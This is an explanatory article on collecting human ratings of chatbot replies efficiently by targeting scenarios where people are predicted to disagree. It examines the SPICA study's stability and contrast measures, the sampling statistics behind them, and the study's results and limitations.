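# Directing human ratings to the scenarios where people are predicted to disagree

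## Scenario banks and the cost of human ratings

Developers of AI chatbots collect human ratings to find out how people want the systems to answer. In a typical study, paid participants read a message that a user might send and several possible replies, then score each reply. Developers use the scores to compare models, train them, or describe what a particular group finds acceptable. The ratings cost money, and a large share of them add little information because nearly everyone gives the same score on many questions. Some researchers therefore propose predicting where people will disagree and collecting ratings there. The value of this approach depends on how much effort it saves and whether the ratings still describe the people who gave them.

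### Scenarios, banks and groups

A user might ask a chatbot, "Should I believe in God?" The chatbot could politely refuse and suggest talking to someone else, set out people's reasons for believing and for not believing, or pick a side and argue for it. People will probably disagree about these replies. One person might find the refusal evasive, while another might think a machine shouldn't give a verdict on God. A scenario consists of the prompt, the replies and the scores people give those replies.

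In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) use that question to illustrate a system for steering a language model toward a chosen group's preferences. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves scenarios the group has already rated from a stored collection, called the scenario bank, and adds them to the model's instructions as examples. Chen and colleagues sort replies into five classes: a refusal, a terse factual reply, a detailed factual reply, a reply that goes through several perspectives, and an opinionated reply. Scoring all five for the same prompt shows how each compares with the alternatives. For example, a refusal that scores 2 ranks below the other replies if they score 4, but above them if they score 1.

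Chen and colleagues took their prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. In some conversations people chatted freely, and in others they followed guidance to raise values or controversial subjects. Chen and colleagues dropped the free conversations, which were mostly simple requests for information, and drew at random from the rest. A group's average score over such a bank of prompts therefore describes its views on fairly contentious questions, which are a small part of what people type into a chatbot.

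The people who score the replies are called raters, or annotators in much of the literature. Chen and colleagues recruited theirs from the US population through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They divided the raters into four groups by party (Republican or Democrat) and by whether they regularly take part in religious activities, and guaranteed every scenario two raters from each group.

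A developer who cannot afford ratings for the whole bank has to choose a sample. Uniform sampling gives every scenario the same chance of selection, while targeted sampling gives a higher chance to scenarios or raters whose ratings the developer expects to be more useful. That expectation often rests on predicted disagreement, an estimate of how much people will differ on a scenario, made before most of the ratings are collected.

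### What a small bank costs

Each participant in this stage of Chen and colleagues' study rated five replies to each of 15 prompts and answered five attention checks. The median participant took 30 minutes, which comes to 6 dollars at the pay rate of 12 dollars an hour. For all 544 participants, the total is about 3,260 dollars if the average time was the same as the median.

Two raters from each of four groups rated each of the 510 prompts, separately for the replies of two language models. That makes 8,160 occasions on which one person works through one scenario, and at 15 occasions per person it takes 544 people. Each occasion costs 40 cents, for a total of $3,264, excluding the website's fees and the 360 further participants who later judged the finished system.

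These costs seem manageable, but two raters per group is the smallest number that can reveal disagreement within a group. Suppose half of a group gives the refusal the lowest score and the other half gives it the highest. Two randomly chosen raters will give the same score half the time, and the bank will then record a consensus that does not exist. With ten raters per group, the chance that they all agree falls to about 1 in 500, but wages for the same prompts rise to about 16,000 dollars. Ten raters from each of twenty groups would cost over 80,000 dollars for a bank of only 510 questions. Chen and colleagues also expect recruitment to get harder as the number of groups grows.

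They also doubt that their way of collecting prompts was efficient. They write that many user questions may have no controversial replies, and that even the controversial conversations keep returning to similar points of contention. So part of the $3,260 probably paid for answers that a sensible person could have guessed.

### Three aims that need different samples

The value of a rating depends on which of three aims the developer has. The first is to estimate a group's mean rating over the whole bank. The second is to learn how ratings are distributed on each scenario, which distinguishes a reply that everyone rates 3 from one that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. The third is to train or steer a model, in which case the ratings matter only through their effect on the model's behaviour.

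For a group average, breadth wins. Suppose a developer picks N scenarios at random from a large bank and gets K independent ratings of the refusal on each. The variance of the estimated average is then

B/N + W/(N × K),

where B measures how much the scenarios' own averages differ from one another and W measures how much raters differ on a single scenario. The budget fixes N × K, so it fixes the second term. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the best plan is a new scenario for every rating. With 1,000 ratings and both B and W equal to 1, one rater per scenario gives a standard error of about 0.04 points. Ten raters on each of 100 scenarios give about 0.10.

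Collecting one rating per item is useless for learning distributions, since a single rating has no spread. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied a related trade-off by simulation. They fitted their simulator to real datasets of human labels and created two artificial models, one that matched the distribution of human answers and one with added noise. They tried different ways of splitting budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and checked when a statistical test could tell the two models apart. On every dataset, no more than 1,000 ratings were needed to do this with at least one measure of model quality, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten raters per item.

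The result depended a good deal on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a developer who only wants to know whether a model matches the majority vote should generally use more items, while one who cares about the range of opinion should use more raters per item. They compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant by having a thousand people each try one meal or having twenty people all try the same fifty meals. These simulations concern comparisons between two models, so the threshold of ten raters does not carry over directly to describing a group, but capturing a group's range of opinion should also require more raters per item.

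Targeting makes the conflict sharper. In a bank of 100 scenarios, for example, a group might agree on 80 and give the refusal a 2 each time. On the other 20, three quarters of the group give the refusal a 5 and one quarter give it a 1, for an average of 4. The true group average is 2.4. A developer who takes half of the ratings from the divided scenarios learns much more about the split, but gets an average of 3.0 if nobody corrects for the choice, which considerably overstates how much the group likes refusals.

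A sample weighted towards scenarios where people are predicted to disagree might not harm training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) showed that choosing a sample for its informativeness biases estimates made from it, because the sample no longer follows the population. Correcting this bias improved simple models such as linear regression. In deep neural networks, the kind of model behind chatbots, the correction could be ineffective or even harmful, because the bias sometimes helped the networks generalise from little data.

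Steering a system with examples may require another kind of scenario sample. Chen and colleagues designed their retrieval to favour scenarios on which a group's members agree and have clear preferences, because these better show what the group wants. Spending the whole rating budget on scenarios that split the group would probably leave such a system with too few usable examples.

### Which scenarios, how many raters, which raters

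A developer can target ratings by choosing which scenarios to have rated, by keeping the whole bank but varying the number of raters per scenario, or by choosing which people to ask. A study of one approach may tell us little about the others. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends varying the number of raters, with more for items likely to divide opinion and fewer where consensus is strong.

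The choice of scenarios and the choice of raters interact. Suppose every Democrat gives a reply a 5 and every Republican gives it a 1. The scenario divides people as sharply as the scale allows, but one rater from each party is enough to show the split, and more raters would add nothing. If Democrats instead disagree among themselves, more Democrats need to rate the reply to show it. A single prediction that people will disagree doesn't distinguish these two cases, so it isn't enough to decide whom to ask.

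Choosing raters also raises ordinary survey problems. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, liken building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and recommend the same precautions: defining the target population, recruiting by quotas, and reweighting the answers if some kinds of people are missing. Chen and colleagues took no extra steps to make their participants representative, and they warn readers against drawing conclusions about Republicans or religious people at large.

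Each person usually rates many items, and a severe rater lowers every score they give, so 15 ratings from one person carry less information about a group than 15 ratings from 15 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. To tell a better model from a worse one by accuracy, they needed 500 ratings when they treated raters on different comments as unconnected, and 2,500 when they kept the batches together. On some other measures the requirement only doubled, to 1,000. The same caution applies to the SPICA bank, where the 8,160 occasions came from 544 people, or 136 in each group. Giving those people more scenarios to rate would not make the 136 more representative of their group.

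### Why disagreement counts as information

For decades researchers who built labelled datasets treated disagreement as a defect. They commonly collected three to five labels per item and kept the majority's answer, which made sense for tasks such as tagging parts of speech, where they could assume one correct answer. As Xu and colleagues recount, that assumption weakened once annotators had to judge hate speech or the quality of a chatbot's advice, because careful people still disagreed about the same item. In 2022 Plank introduced the term "human label variation" to separate such legitimate differences from misread instructions and misplaced clicks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found support for this distinction in chatbot ratings. In *Diverging Preferences*, they examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared pairs of replies, and found diverging preferences on 39%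 of pairs in one and 24% in the other. When they coded samples of the divergent pairs by hand, errors in the replies, which some annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24% of them. Most of the other disagreements came from unclear prompts or personal taste.

The same coding suggests caution about targeting. Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, at 38% and 44%, because some people like long answers and others don't. Disputes over whether the chatbot should comply or refuse made up only 5% and 4%. A developer who sends raters wherever disagreement is likely in ordinary chatbot traffic may therefore collect mostly opinions about length and formatting. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the classes of reply in advance, but they don't remove it, since a detailed factual reply is also likely to be longer than a terse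 one.

The idea of putting more effort where answers vary comes partly from survey sampling. Survey statisticians select people or households at random, with known probabilities, so that they can use the sample to estimate facts about the whole population. They can interview more people in groups whose answers vary more, a practice known as optimal allocation, and still estimate the population's average by weighting the answers.

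The other tradition, active learning, comes from computer science. Settles (2009) writes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that a learning algorithm can reach higher accuracy from fewer labelled examples if it chooses which examples to learn from. The algorithm selects unlabelled items, and a human annotator (the "oracle") labels them. Researchers have since adapted this idea to tasks with no single right answer. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work on selecting items on which annotators are likely to disagree, and methods that divide the labelling between people and language models according to uncertainty.

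Survey statisticians track selection probabilities so that they can estimate a quantity for a population. People doing active learning want a better model and may take only the top-ranked items, which leaves the others with no chance of selection. According to Farquhar and colleagues, almost all active learning research then averages over the chosen items without correcting for how they were selected.

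## Measures of consensus and contrast

Survey statisticians and active-learning researchers both need to quantify disagreement before they can direct effort towards it. Scores on a scale allow several measures of disagreement, which can rank the same scenarios differently. If everyone is indifferent between the replies to a question, for example, consensus is perfect, but a developer learns almost nothing about which reply people prefer.

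### Variance, stability and contrast

The most familiar measure is the variance of the scores that raters give to one reply. If n raters give scores with a mean of m, the variance is

(sum of (score − m)² over the raters) / (n − 1).

Scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3, and each lies 2 points away from it, so the squared distances add up to 16. Dividing by n − 1, where n is the number of raters, gives a variance of 16/3, or 5.33. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* uses this version, which is correct on average when the raters are a random sample of a larger group. If the four raters are the whole group, dividing by n gives their variance, which is 4.

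Chen and colleagues calculate the variance of a group's scores for each reply to a prompt, dividing by n. They average these variances over the replies and call the negative of that average stability. Stability reaches its maximum of 0 when the group's members agree on the score for every reply, and on a five-point scale it can't fall below −4.

Stability compares different people's scores for the same reply, while contrast measures how much one person's scores vary across replies. A rater's contrast is the average squared distance of their scores from their own mean score, and the group's contrast is the average over its raters. Someone who gives every reply the same score has a contrast of 0, whether the score is 1, 3 or 5.

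In symbols, let r(p, y) be rater p's score for reply y, and let n raters each score M replies. Write m(y) for the group's mean score on reply y and m(p) for rater p's own mean. Then

stability = −(1/nM) × sum of (r(p, y) − m(y))²

contrast = (1/nM) × sum of (r(p, y) − m(p))²

where both sums run over every rater and every reply. The table applies them to three scenarios, each with four raters and three replies.

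| Scenario | Scores for the three replies | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four raters give 1, 5, 1 | 0 | 3.56 |
| B | All four raters give 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Two raters give 5, 3, 1 and two give 1, 3, 5 | −2.67 | 2.67 |

Scenarios A and B have the same high stability, so a developer who sends raters wherever stability is low will skip both. This is sensible for estimating a group average, since more ratings would probably repeat the existing ones, but less clearly so for steering a model. In scenario A, the group wants the second reply and rejects the others, which makes a good example for the model to follow. Scenario B provides no such example, and more raters wouldn't produce one.

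In scenario C every rater has a clear preference, but half of them want the opposite of what the other half want. The group's mean is 3 for every reply, as in scenario B. More raters would help here by showing how large each camp is and what kinds of people belong to it.

Low stability can also come from raters who agree about the replies but use the scale differently. Suppose two raters score three replies 3, 5 and 3, and two harsher raters score them 1, 3 and 1. All four prefer the second reply by two points, yet stability is −1. More ratings of this scenario would mostly measure how harsh the raters are. Subtracting each rater's own mean before calculating stability would remove the problem, but it would also hide whether people find any of the replies acceptable.

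The formulas also imply that contrast plus stability equals the variance of the replies' means minus the variance of the raters' means. If all raters are equally harsh, the last term is zero, so contrast is at least as large as the disagreement. Strong disagreement with little contrast in a scenario is therefore a sign that raters differ in harshness, or that some people like every reply and others dislike them all.

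### Where the measures come from

Chen and colleagues adapted both measures from social psychology. In *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, Jackson (1963) proposed measuring norms in organisations by asking members how much they would approve of different things a colleague might do. In one of his hospital examples, a patient whose wife is visiting asks the staff psychiatrist to let him go home with her for three days. Hospital employees rated six possible responses by the psychiatrist, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point approval scale. Jackson plotted the mean approval of each act and called the line a return potential curve, because it shows the approval or disapproval a person could expect in return for each act. He preferred to treat the whole curve as the norm, since its highest point shows only the ideal behaviour.

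A scenario bank has much the same structure, with the user's prompt in place of the hospital situation and the chatbot's possible replies in place of the psychiatrist's acts. Stability is close to what Jackson called crystallization, the amount of agreement within a group. He measured it by summing the variances along the curve, so a low number meant high agreement. Chen and colleagues average the variances and reverse the sign.

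Contrast differs more from its source. Jackson defined intensity as the average height of the curve above or below the point of indifference, ignoring the sign. Chen and colleagues also credit his "range of tolerable behavior", the part of the curve that members approve of, which Jackson found hard to use for anything but description. Intensity is measured from a fixed neutral point, whereas contrast is measured from each rater's own mean. If all four raters give all three replies a 5, intensity is at its maximum and contrast is 0. Contrast is more useful here for choosing between replies, because these raters have no preference among the three, but it wouldn't show that they are enthusiastic about all of them.

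Another weakness of Jackson's intensity is that it can be 0 when a group is split, just as it is when nobody cares. In scenario C, the two camps' ratings cancel out, leaving the curve flat at 3. Samuelson, Quinones and Miyashiro, in *Structural Characteristics of Norms in Resource Dilemmas*, avoid this by taking the absolute value of each person's approval rating before averaging. With 3 as the neutral point, their version gives 2 for scenario A, 0 for B and 1.33 for C.

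Samuelson and colleagues tested Jackson's model on students who believed they were drawing from a pool of 30 points shared by six people. The 64 students in the analysis rated how much they would approve of someone who took anything from 0 to 10 points, on a scale from −3 to 3. Approval peaked at 5 points, an equal share, and the average intensity was 1.82 out of 3. Although the norm of sharing equally was clear, students still disagreed quite a lot about how strongly to approve or disapprove. The variance between students averaged between 2.06 and 2.67 in the four versions of the experiment, so ratings were typically about one and a half points from the mean.

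Jackson warned that members of a group "may agree, however, in their indifference". He expected agreement to be highest where people regard the behaviour as a personal matter. He also found signs that staff in some hospitals felt most strongly about the uses of authority on which they disagreed. If the same is true of chatbot questions, scenarios where people have strong preferences and agree may be fairly rare, and a developer who needs them as examples can't find them by looking for agreement alone.

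In Jackson's later version of the model, from 1975, normative power is intensity multiplied by agreement, and conflict potential is intensity minus normative power, as Samuelson and colleagues describe it. *Opinions as Norms* multiplied the same two measures for telephone survey answers about how people communicate. Chen and colleagues instead score each stored scenario by a weighted sum of its similarity to the new prompt, its stability and its contrast, and they fit the weights by linear regression. Multiplying the measures gives scenario B a zero because nobody feels strongly about it, but a weighted sum still gives it full credit for stability. Conflict potential might be more useful than normative power to a developer deciding where to send more raters, since it is high only where people care and disagree.

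### A problem in the printed formula

The contrast formula above differs slightly from the one Chen and colleagues print. Their equation subtracts the group's mean score for each reply, as their stability equation does. Taken literally, it averages each rater's squared distance from that mean over replies and then over raters. Stability averages the same squared distances over raters and then over replies, and adds a minus sign. When everyone rates every reply, the order of averaging makes no difference, so contrast would equal minus stability.

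The three scenarios would then have contrasts of 0, 0 and 2.67, which wouldn't distinguish strong agreement in scenario A from shared indifference in scenario B. Contrast would also be redundant in the weighted sum, because a regression can't find separate weights for two quantities when one is always the negative of the other.

In the text around the equation, Chen and colleagues instead define contrast as the variance between replies within each annotator's scores, which they say shows how much the annotator cares about telling the replies apart. This definition requires subtracting the annotator's own mean, so the printed equation probably contains a notation error. Their code is public, and anyone reusing the measure should check which mean it subtracts.

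### Camps and groups

Variance also leaves out the shape of a disagreement. Eight people scoring one reply might give four 2s and four 4s; one 1, six 3s and one 5; or four 1s and four 3s. The population variance is 1 in each case, but only the first set comes from two evenly matched camps on opposite sides of the scale.

The usual statistics for detecting two peaks in a distribution become unstable with around five raters per item, according to *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. It therefore proposes an opposition index:

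2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid).

On a five-point scale, P_low is the share of raters who give one of the two lowest scores, P_mid is the share who give the middle score, and P_high is the share who give one of the two highest. The index is 1 for the group with four 2s and four 4s, and about 0.06 for the group with six 3s. It is 0 for the group with only 1s and 3s because nobody gave a high score. In scenario C, it is 1 for the first and third replies and 0 for the second.

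Neutral raters lower the index twice, by shrinking both camps and by reducing the last factor. If 30% of people score a reply low, 30% score it high and 40% choose the middle, the index is only 0.36. The index also doesn't measure how extreme the camps are. An even split between 2s and 4s scores the same as an even split between 1s and 5s, although the variance of the second is four times as large. A developer worried about replies that some people strongly reject would do better to look at variance as well.

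To find out whether the split follows a boundary between known groups, which none of these numbers shows, a developer can calculate the gap between group means. This is one group's mean score for a reply minus another group's. Suppose two Democrats and two Republicans rate scenario C. If both Democrats give the three replies 5, 3 and 1 and both Republicans give them 1, 3 and 5, the gap is 4 points on the first and third replies, and stability within each party is 0. If each party instead has one rater with each set of scores, every gap is 0 and stability within each party is −2.67. Stability across all four raters and the opposition index are the same in both cases. When the split is within both parties, the developer should probably ask raters about something other than party.

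Two groups can have the same mean rating even when the members of one agree and the members of the other are divided. Developers therefore need the variance within each group as well as the gap between the means.

### What two raters can show

All of these measures are noisy when few people rate a scenario. For normally distributed scores from n raters, the standard error of the estimated variance is the true variance multiplied by √(2/(n − 1)). That is about 1.4 times the true variance with two raters, 0.71 times with five, 0.47 times with ten and 0.2 times with 51.

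With two raters, the estimated variance will be less than a tenth of the true variance about a quarter of the time, and more than 2.7 times the true variance about one time in ten. Suppose every scenario in a bank were equally divisive. A developer who had two people rate each scenario and picked the tenth with the highest estimates would, by chance, get a list that looked far more divisive than the rest. Most of the apparent difference would disappear if more people rated the scenarios.

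Real scores aren't normally distributed, and the noise in the estimated variance depends on how people disagree. If a group divides evenly between 1s and 5s, the variance estimated from ten raters has a standard error of about 15%. If one person in ten gives a 1 and everyone else gives a 5, the standard error is about 86%, and about a third of the time all ten raters will give a 5. Disagreements between a small minority and everyone else are therefore the hardest to find from a first round of ratings, even when the minority feels strongly.

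Averaging over several replies makes stability somewhat more reliable than the variance of a single reply. With two raters, normal scores and independent errors, using five replies would cut the standard error from 1.4 to about 0.6 times the true variance. The real improvement is smaller because the same two people score all five replies, so an unusually harsh rater affects every one.

Dividing by n causes another problem when some scenarios have more raters than others. If the true variance is 1, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.5 on average with two raters and 0.9 with ten. This hardly matters when every scenario has the same number of raters, because all the variances shrink by the same proportion. But targeting deliberately gives some scenarios more raters, and those scenarios would look less stable simply because more people had rated them. Dividing by n − 1 instead removes this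 bias.

The opposition index has a similar bias. With five raters it can't exceed 0.8, because the closest they can come to an even split is three against two. If a large group is evenly split with nobody neutral, five raters drawn at random from it give an average index of 0.63, and ten give 0.75. The index therefore isn't directly comparable across scenarios with different numbers of raters.

Gaps between groups have the opposite error, because they tend to look too large when there are few raters. If two groups hold identical views and scores within each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean scores of two raters from each group will differ by about 0.8 points on average. A developer who used a small pilot study to look for conflicts between groups would therefore find many that don't exist. Contrast can be measured with fewer people. Even one rater who scores all the replies is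 enough for a usable estimate, although that person's strong preferences may not be typical of the group.

### People who disagree with themselves

Some of the variance between raters comes from people who would give a different answer if asked again. A group of undecided people can produce the same scores as two groups with settled, opposing views. A developer can distinguish the two cases by asking the same people twice, but not by adding more raters.

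Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 1,649 people in the United States ten scenarios each. In each scenario, an AI system had to choose between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little in savings and no new job wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The AI can discuss the consequences first, or it can write the letter as requested. Participants then saw all ten scenarios again with the options reversed. Mitic and colleagues counted a pair of answers as discordant if the participant favoured a different value the second time.

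Discordance ranged from 11.5% for the resignation letter to 26.7% for a scenario that set honesty against equity. In a simple model where each person either has a firm view or flips a coin, half of the coin flippers would repeat their answer by chance. The share of people without a firm view would then be twice the discordance rate, or about 23% for the resignation letter and 53% for honesty against equity.

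Mitic and colleagues interpret discordance as a sign that people are nearly indifferent between the two options, and they support this with response times. Across the ten scenarios, those with more discordance had longer median response times (Spearman rank correlation of 0.84). Participants took an average of 9 seconds longer on their discordant pairs than on their concordant ones. These slower answers count against careless clicking as the main explanation and suggest that many of these people were torn between the options, since someone who didn't care could have answered quickly. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and longer or more confusing scenarios could cause both slow answers and changed ones.

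How often people change their minds doesn't always reflect how much they disagree with each other. In one scenario, a user asked for help with a satirical sketch that relied on stereotypes about men. Among participants who answered consistently, 74% chose autonomy, which meant helping with the sketch as planned. In another scenario, which set helpfulness against equity, only 52% of the consistent participants were on the majority side. Yet discordance, which is how often people changed their minds, was almost the same, at 17.9% for the sketch and 17.8% for the other scenario. A developer who looked only at discordance would have missed the difference between a clear majority and a nearly even split.

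The same method works for scores on a scale. If each rater scores a reply twice, half of the average squared difference between their two scores estimates the variance due to wavering. If the variance between raters is 1.5 and the average squared difference is 1, wavering accounts for 0.5 and lasting differences between people account for the remaining 1.0. Repeating every rating would double the cost, so a developer would probably do it only for a small sample of scenarios. The estimate of wavering may also be too low if people remember their first answers. Mitic and colleagues' participants typically finished both rounds in 14 minutes, so some may have repeated a choice from memory.

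## An experiment with recruited raters

Chen and colleagues calculated stability and contrast from only two raters per group, so each value was noisy. They did this after people had rated the scenarios, to choose which ones to show a language model as examples. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about whether the measures pick out useful scenarios, but not about whether a developer could have paid for fewer ratings.

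### Choosing examples for a new question

The prompts came from PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 and scored the replies. Chen and colleagues kept only the prompts because developers had already trained PRISM's models towards a common set of values, so the replies didn't cover what every group might want. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that can run on local hardware, wrote new replies in the five classes.

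Chen and colleagues drew 585 prompts at random and split them into a scenario bank of 360, a development set of 150 for tuning the system, and a final test set of 75. Two people from each of the four groups, defined by party and religious participation, rated every scenario in the bank and the development set. They scored both the reply and the general strategy behind it from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate).

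For each new question, the system looks for a stored scenario whose ratings resemble the ones the new question would get. Suppose one rater gives scores of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 1 to the five replies to a new question, and another gives 1, 4, 5, 5 and 3 to the matching replies to a stored question. The scores differ by 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 points. The squares of these differences average 1.2, and the square root of that average is the error, 1.10 points. Chen and colleagues averaged this error over every pairing of a rater from one scenario with a rater from the other.

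The system can't calculate the error for a question that nobody has rated. The weighted sum of similarity, stability and contrast serves to predict it, with weights that Chen and colleagues fitted separately for each group:

predicted error = a × text similarity + b × stability + c × contrast + d.

Text similarity measures how close two prompts are in meaning, according to a separate language model. The system picks the stored scenarios with the lowest predicted error. The baseline uses text similarity alone, as earlier systems of this kind did.

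### Why the retrieval error fell

Adding stability and contrast reduced the average error from 1.602 to 1.419 points with GPT-4o's replies, and from 1.597 to 1.435 with Llama's. Chen and colleagues measured this on the same 150 prompts they had used to fit the weights. The baseline is a special case of the formula, with no weight on the two new measures, so the fitted formula should usually beat it on those prompts. Chen and colleagues say the result "should not be surprising". Testing on the same prompts probably didn't exaggerate the improvement by much, because the regression fitted only four numbers to up to 54,000 pairs of prompts.

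The way they calculated the error probably matters more. For each reply, the average squared difference between the two sets of raters' ratings is the sum of three parts: the variance among the stored scenario's raters, the variance among the new question's raters, and the squared gap between the two means. Averaged over the replies, the first part is the negative of the stored scenario's stability. Choosing more stable scenarios therefore lowers the error even if their mean ratings match the new question no better.

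Suppose two stored scenarios have the same mean ratings as a new question, whose raters have a variance of 1. If the first scenario's raters also have a variance of 1, its typical error is √2, or about 1.41. If the second scenario's raters all agree, its typical error is 1. The fall from 1.602 to 1.419 is a drop of about 0.55 in squared error so, as a rough estimate, retrieved scenarios with 0.55 less variance would explain the whole improvement. An example on which a group agrees may still be a better guide for a model, but the retrieval error doesn't measure that.

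The formula may also keep choosing the same scenarios, because a stored scenario's stability and contrast don't depend on what the user asks. A few scenarios with high values could become the examples for very different questions. This would do little harm if a group liked the same kind of reply on most topics, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the religious groups' preferences did depend less on the prompt. With Llama's replies, the error fell by 0.18 points for religious Democrats and 0.44 for religious Republicans, but by only 0.01 and 0.02 for their non-religious counterparts.

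For the non-religious groups, the regression sometimes gave text similarity the wrong sign, so the system favored examples less like the new question. Chen and colleagues suggest that non-religious people may see less in common between different religious topics. The cause could also be noise, since each group had only two raters.

### What raters thought of the finished replies

Before the final test, Chen and colleagues had 240 people compare four ways of presenting the chosen examples in the model's instructions. Each format showed either the group's favourite reply alone or its favourite and least favourite together, and gave either the actual text or only a description of the strategy behind it. Each participant also rated a control reply, which the same model wrote without any examples. With GPT-4o, showing the favourite and least favourite together did best, scoring 0.10 points above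 the control, while showing only the favourite scored 0.04 below it. None of the four formats reliably improved Llama's scores.

Another 120 people rated replies to the 75 test prompts. Across all four groups, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.072 points above the control with SPICA's examples in the good-and-bad format, and 0.019 above it with the baseline's. Llama's replies scored 0.005 above the control with SPICA's examples and 0.051 below it with the baseline's. None of these differences was statistically significant. The table shows the GPT-4o results by group, with retrieval error from the development set and ratings from the final test.

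| Group | Retrieval error, baseline | Retrieval error, SPICA | Rating against control, baseline | Rating against control, SPICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | 1.524 | 1.263 | +0.113 | +0.100 |
| Non-religious Democrats | 1.644 | 1.475 | +0.127 | +0.047 |
| Religious Republicans | 1.710 | 1.500 | −0.074 | +0.089 |
| Non-religious Republicans | 1.531 | 1.439 | −0.111 | +0.052 |
| All four pooled | 1.600 | 1.524 | +0.070 | +0.052 |

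Non-religious and religious Republicans both rated SPICA's replies 0.16 points higher than the baseline's (p = 0.044 and p = 0.051, respectively). Both groups had preferred the control to the baseline, while both Democratic groups had preferred the baseline. Every group rated GPT-4o's replies with SPICA above the control's. Chen and colleagues describe this as a more equitable outcome and suggest that SPICA mainly helped groups whose views existing models represent poorly. But Democrats rated SPICA's replies slightly lower than the baseline's. With Llama, two groups rated SPICA's replies above the control's and two rated them below.

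These results come from very few people. Chen and colleagues set aside a third of the 120 participants to judge the pooled version, which leaves 80 for four groups and two models, or about ten per group for each model. A gain of 0.16 points is equivalent to about one judgement in six going up by a single point, or two to three judgements per person if each judged 15 prompts, as in the first stage. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of their top ten models. The SPICA comparison is more precise because the same people rated both versions, but ten raters is still a small number.

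The two SPICA formats, four groups and two models also give 16 comparisons with the baseline. If SPICA made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a more than 50% chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05. The matching gains in both Republican groups make chance a less likely explanation, though they don't rule it out.

Even if the gain is real, stability and contrast may not be the cause, because the format changed along with the choice of examples. The baseline showed the model only the best-rated reply to each retrieved question, whereas this version of SPICA showed the best and the worst. In the earlier comparison, where the choice of examples stayed the same, switching between these two formats made a difference of 0.14 points with GPT-4o, which is larger than SPICA's 0.053-point advantage over the baseline in the final test. A fair test of stability and contrast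 would give the baseline the same format as SPICA.

Lower retrieval error didn't reliably lead to better-liked replies either. With GPT-4o, error fell most for religious Democrats, but their ratings barely changed. Error fell least for non-religious Republicans, yet their ratings rose as much as any group's. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer shouldn't assume that measuring retrieval error can replace asking people about the finished replies.

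Chen and colleagues also pooled the four groups into one. SPICA's replies then scored slightly below the baseline's with both models, although the retrieval error with Llama fell from 1.594 to 1.404. They explain that a mixed population has few consistent norms for the measures to detect, and they expect SPICA to help less in any group whose members share little. The pooled group's stability values were more reliable because each scenario had eight raters instead of two, but this didn't help. Text similarity was largely sufficient for a developer who wants one model for everybody.

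### A bank tilted towards controversy

Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant for two unguided conversations, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants tended to discuss popular culture, recipes and travel in the unguided conversations, and turned more often to abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked to discuss something controversial. Chen and colleagues left out the unguided conversations, which made up about a third of the total.

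They warn that this choice put controversial scenarios first and that PRISM has its own limitations, so the bank probably captures some values better than others. They advise against using the results to draw conclusions about the scenarios or the groups.

Results from PRISM support the warning. Kirk and colleagues found that the open model zephyr-7b ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who kept only one kind of conversation could choose the wrong model for the other. Restoring the unguided conversations wouldn't make the bank representative, because participants were told to discuss their values or controversial subjects in two thirds of PRISM. The participants were also English-speaking online workers, and disproportionately white, Western and educated.

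Chen and colleagues argue that any such bias at least applies to all the systems they compared, which makes the comparison between SPICA and the baseline fair within this bank. But SPICA may not have the same advantage on ordinary questions. For example, people may agree so widely about how a chatbot should answer a request for a recipe that a group's own examples add nothing.

### What follows for collecting ratings

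All 510 scenarios in the bank and development set had ratings before SPICA chose any examples. Chen and colleagues did not try a smaller bank or compare random with targeted selection of scenarios, so they could not estimate how much money or effort targeting might save. To use stability and contrast for targeting, a developer would have to predict them for unrated scenarios, or collect a few ratings first and then decide which scenarios need more.

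Chen and colleagues have made their data public, so the data could still support a first test of whether fewer ratings would be enough. Someone could cut the bank from 360 scenarios to 180 at random and measure how much worse the retrieved examples get. They could then do the same with 180 scenarios chosen by predictions made without looking at the ratings, and compare the results. If SPICA does keep retrieving the same few examples, a much smaller bank might work nearly as well. A convincing test would also need new people to judge the finished replies, because of the problems with retrieval error.

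Chen and colleagues consider existing conversations an inefficient source of scenarios. PRISM does contain a lot of repetition. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of its opening prompts into 22 topics, and in one cluster 14 people had all asked whether God exists. Chen and colleagues propose that agents built on language models talk with members of a group and work with them to write and refine new scenarios, instead of choosing better among existing conversations. These scenarios could better demonstrate the group's values, or be more controversial and help settle where its limits lie.

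A few raters may be enough to confirm that a group agrees on a demonstration, but controversial cases would need many more. A developer also couldn't use newly written scenarios alone to estimate how a group feels about typical questions, because the chance of drawing those scenarios from ordinary chatbot traffic is unknown.

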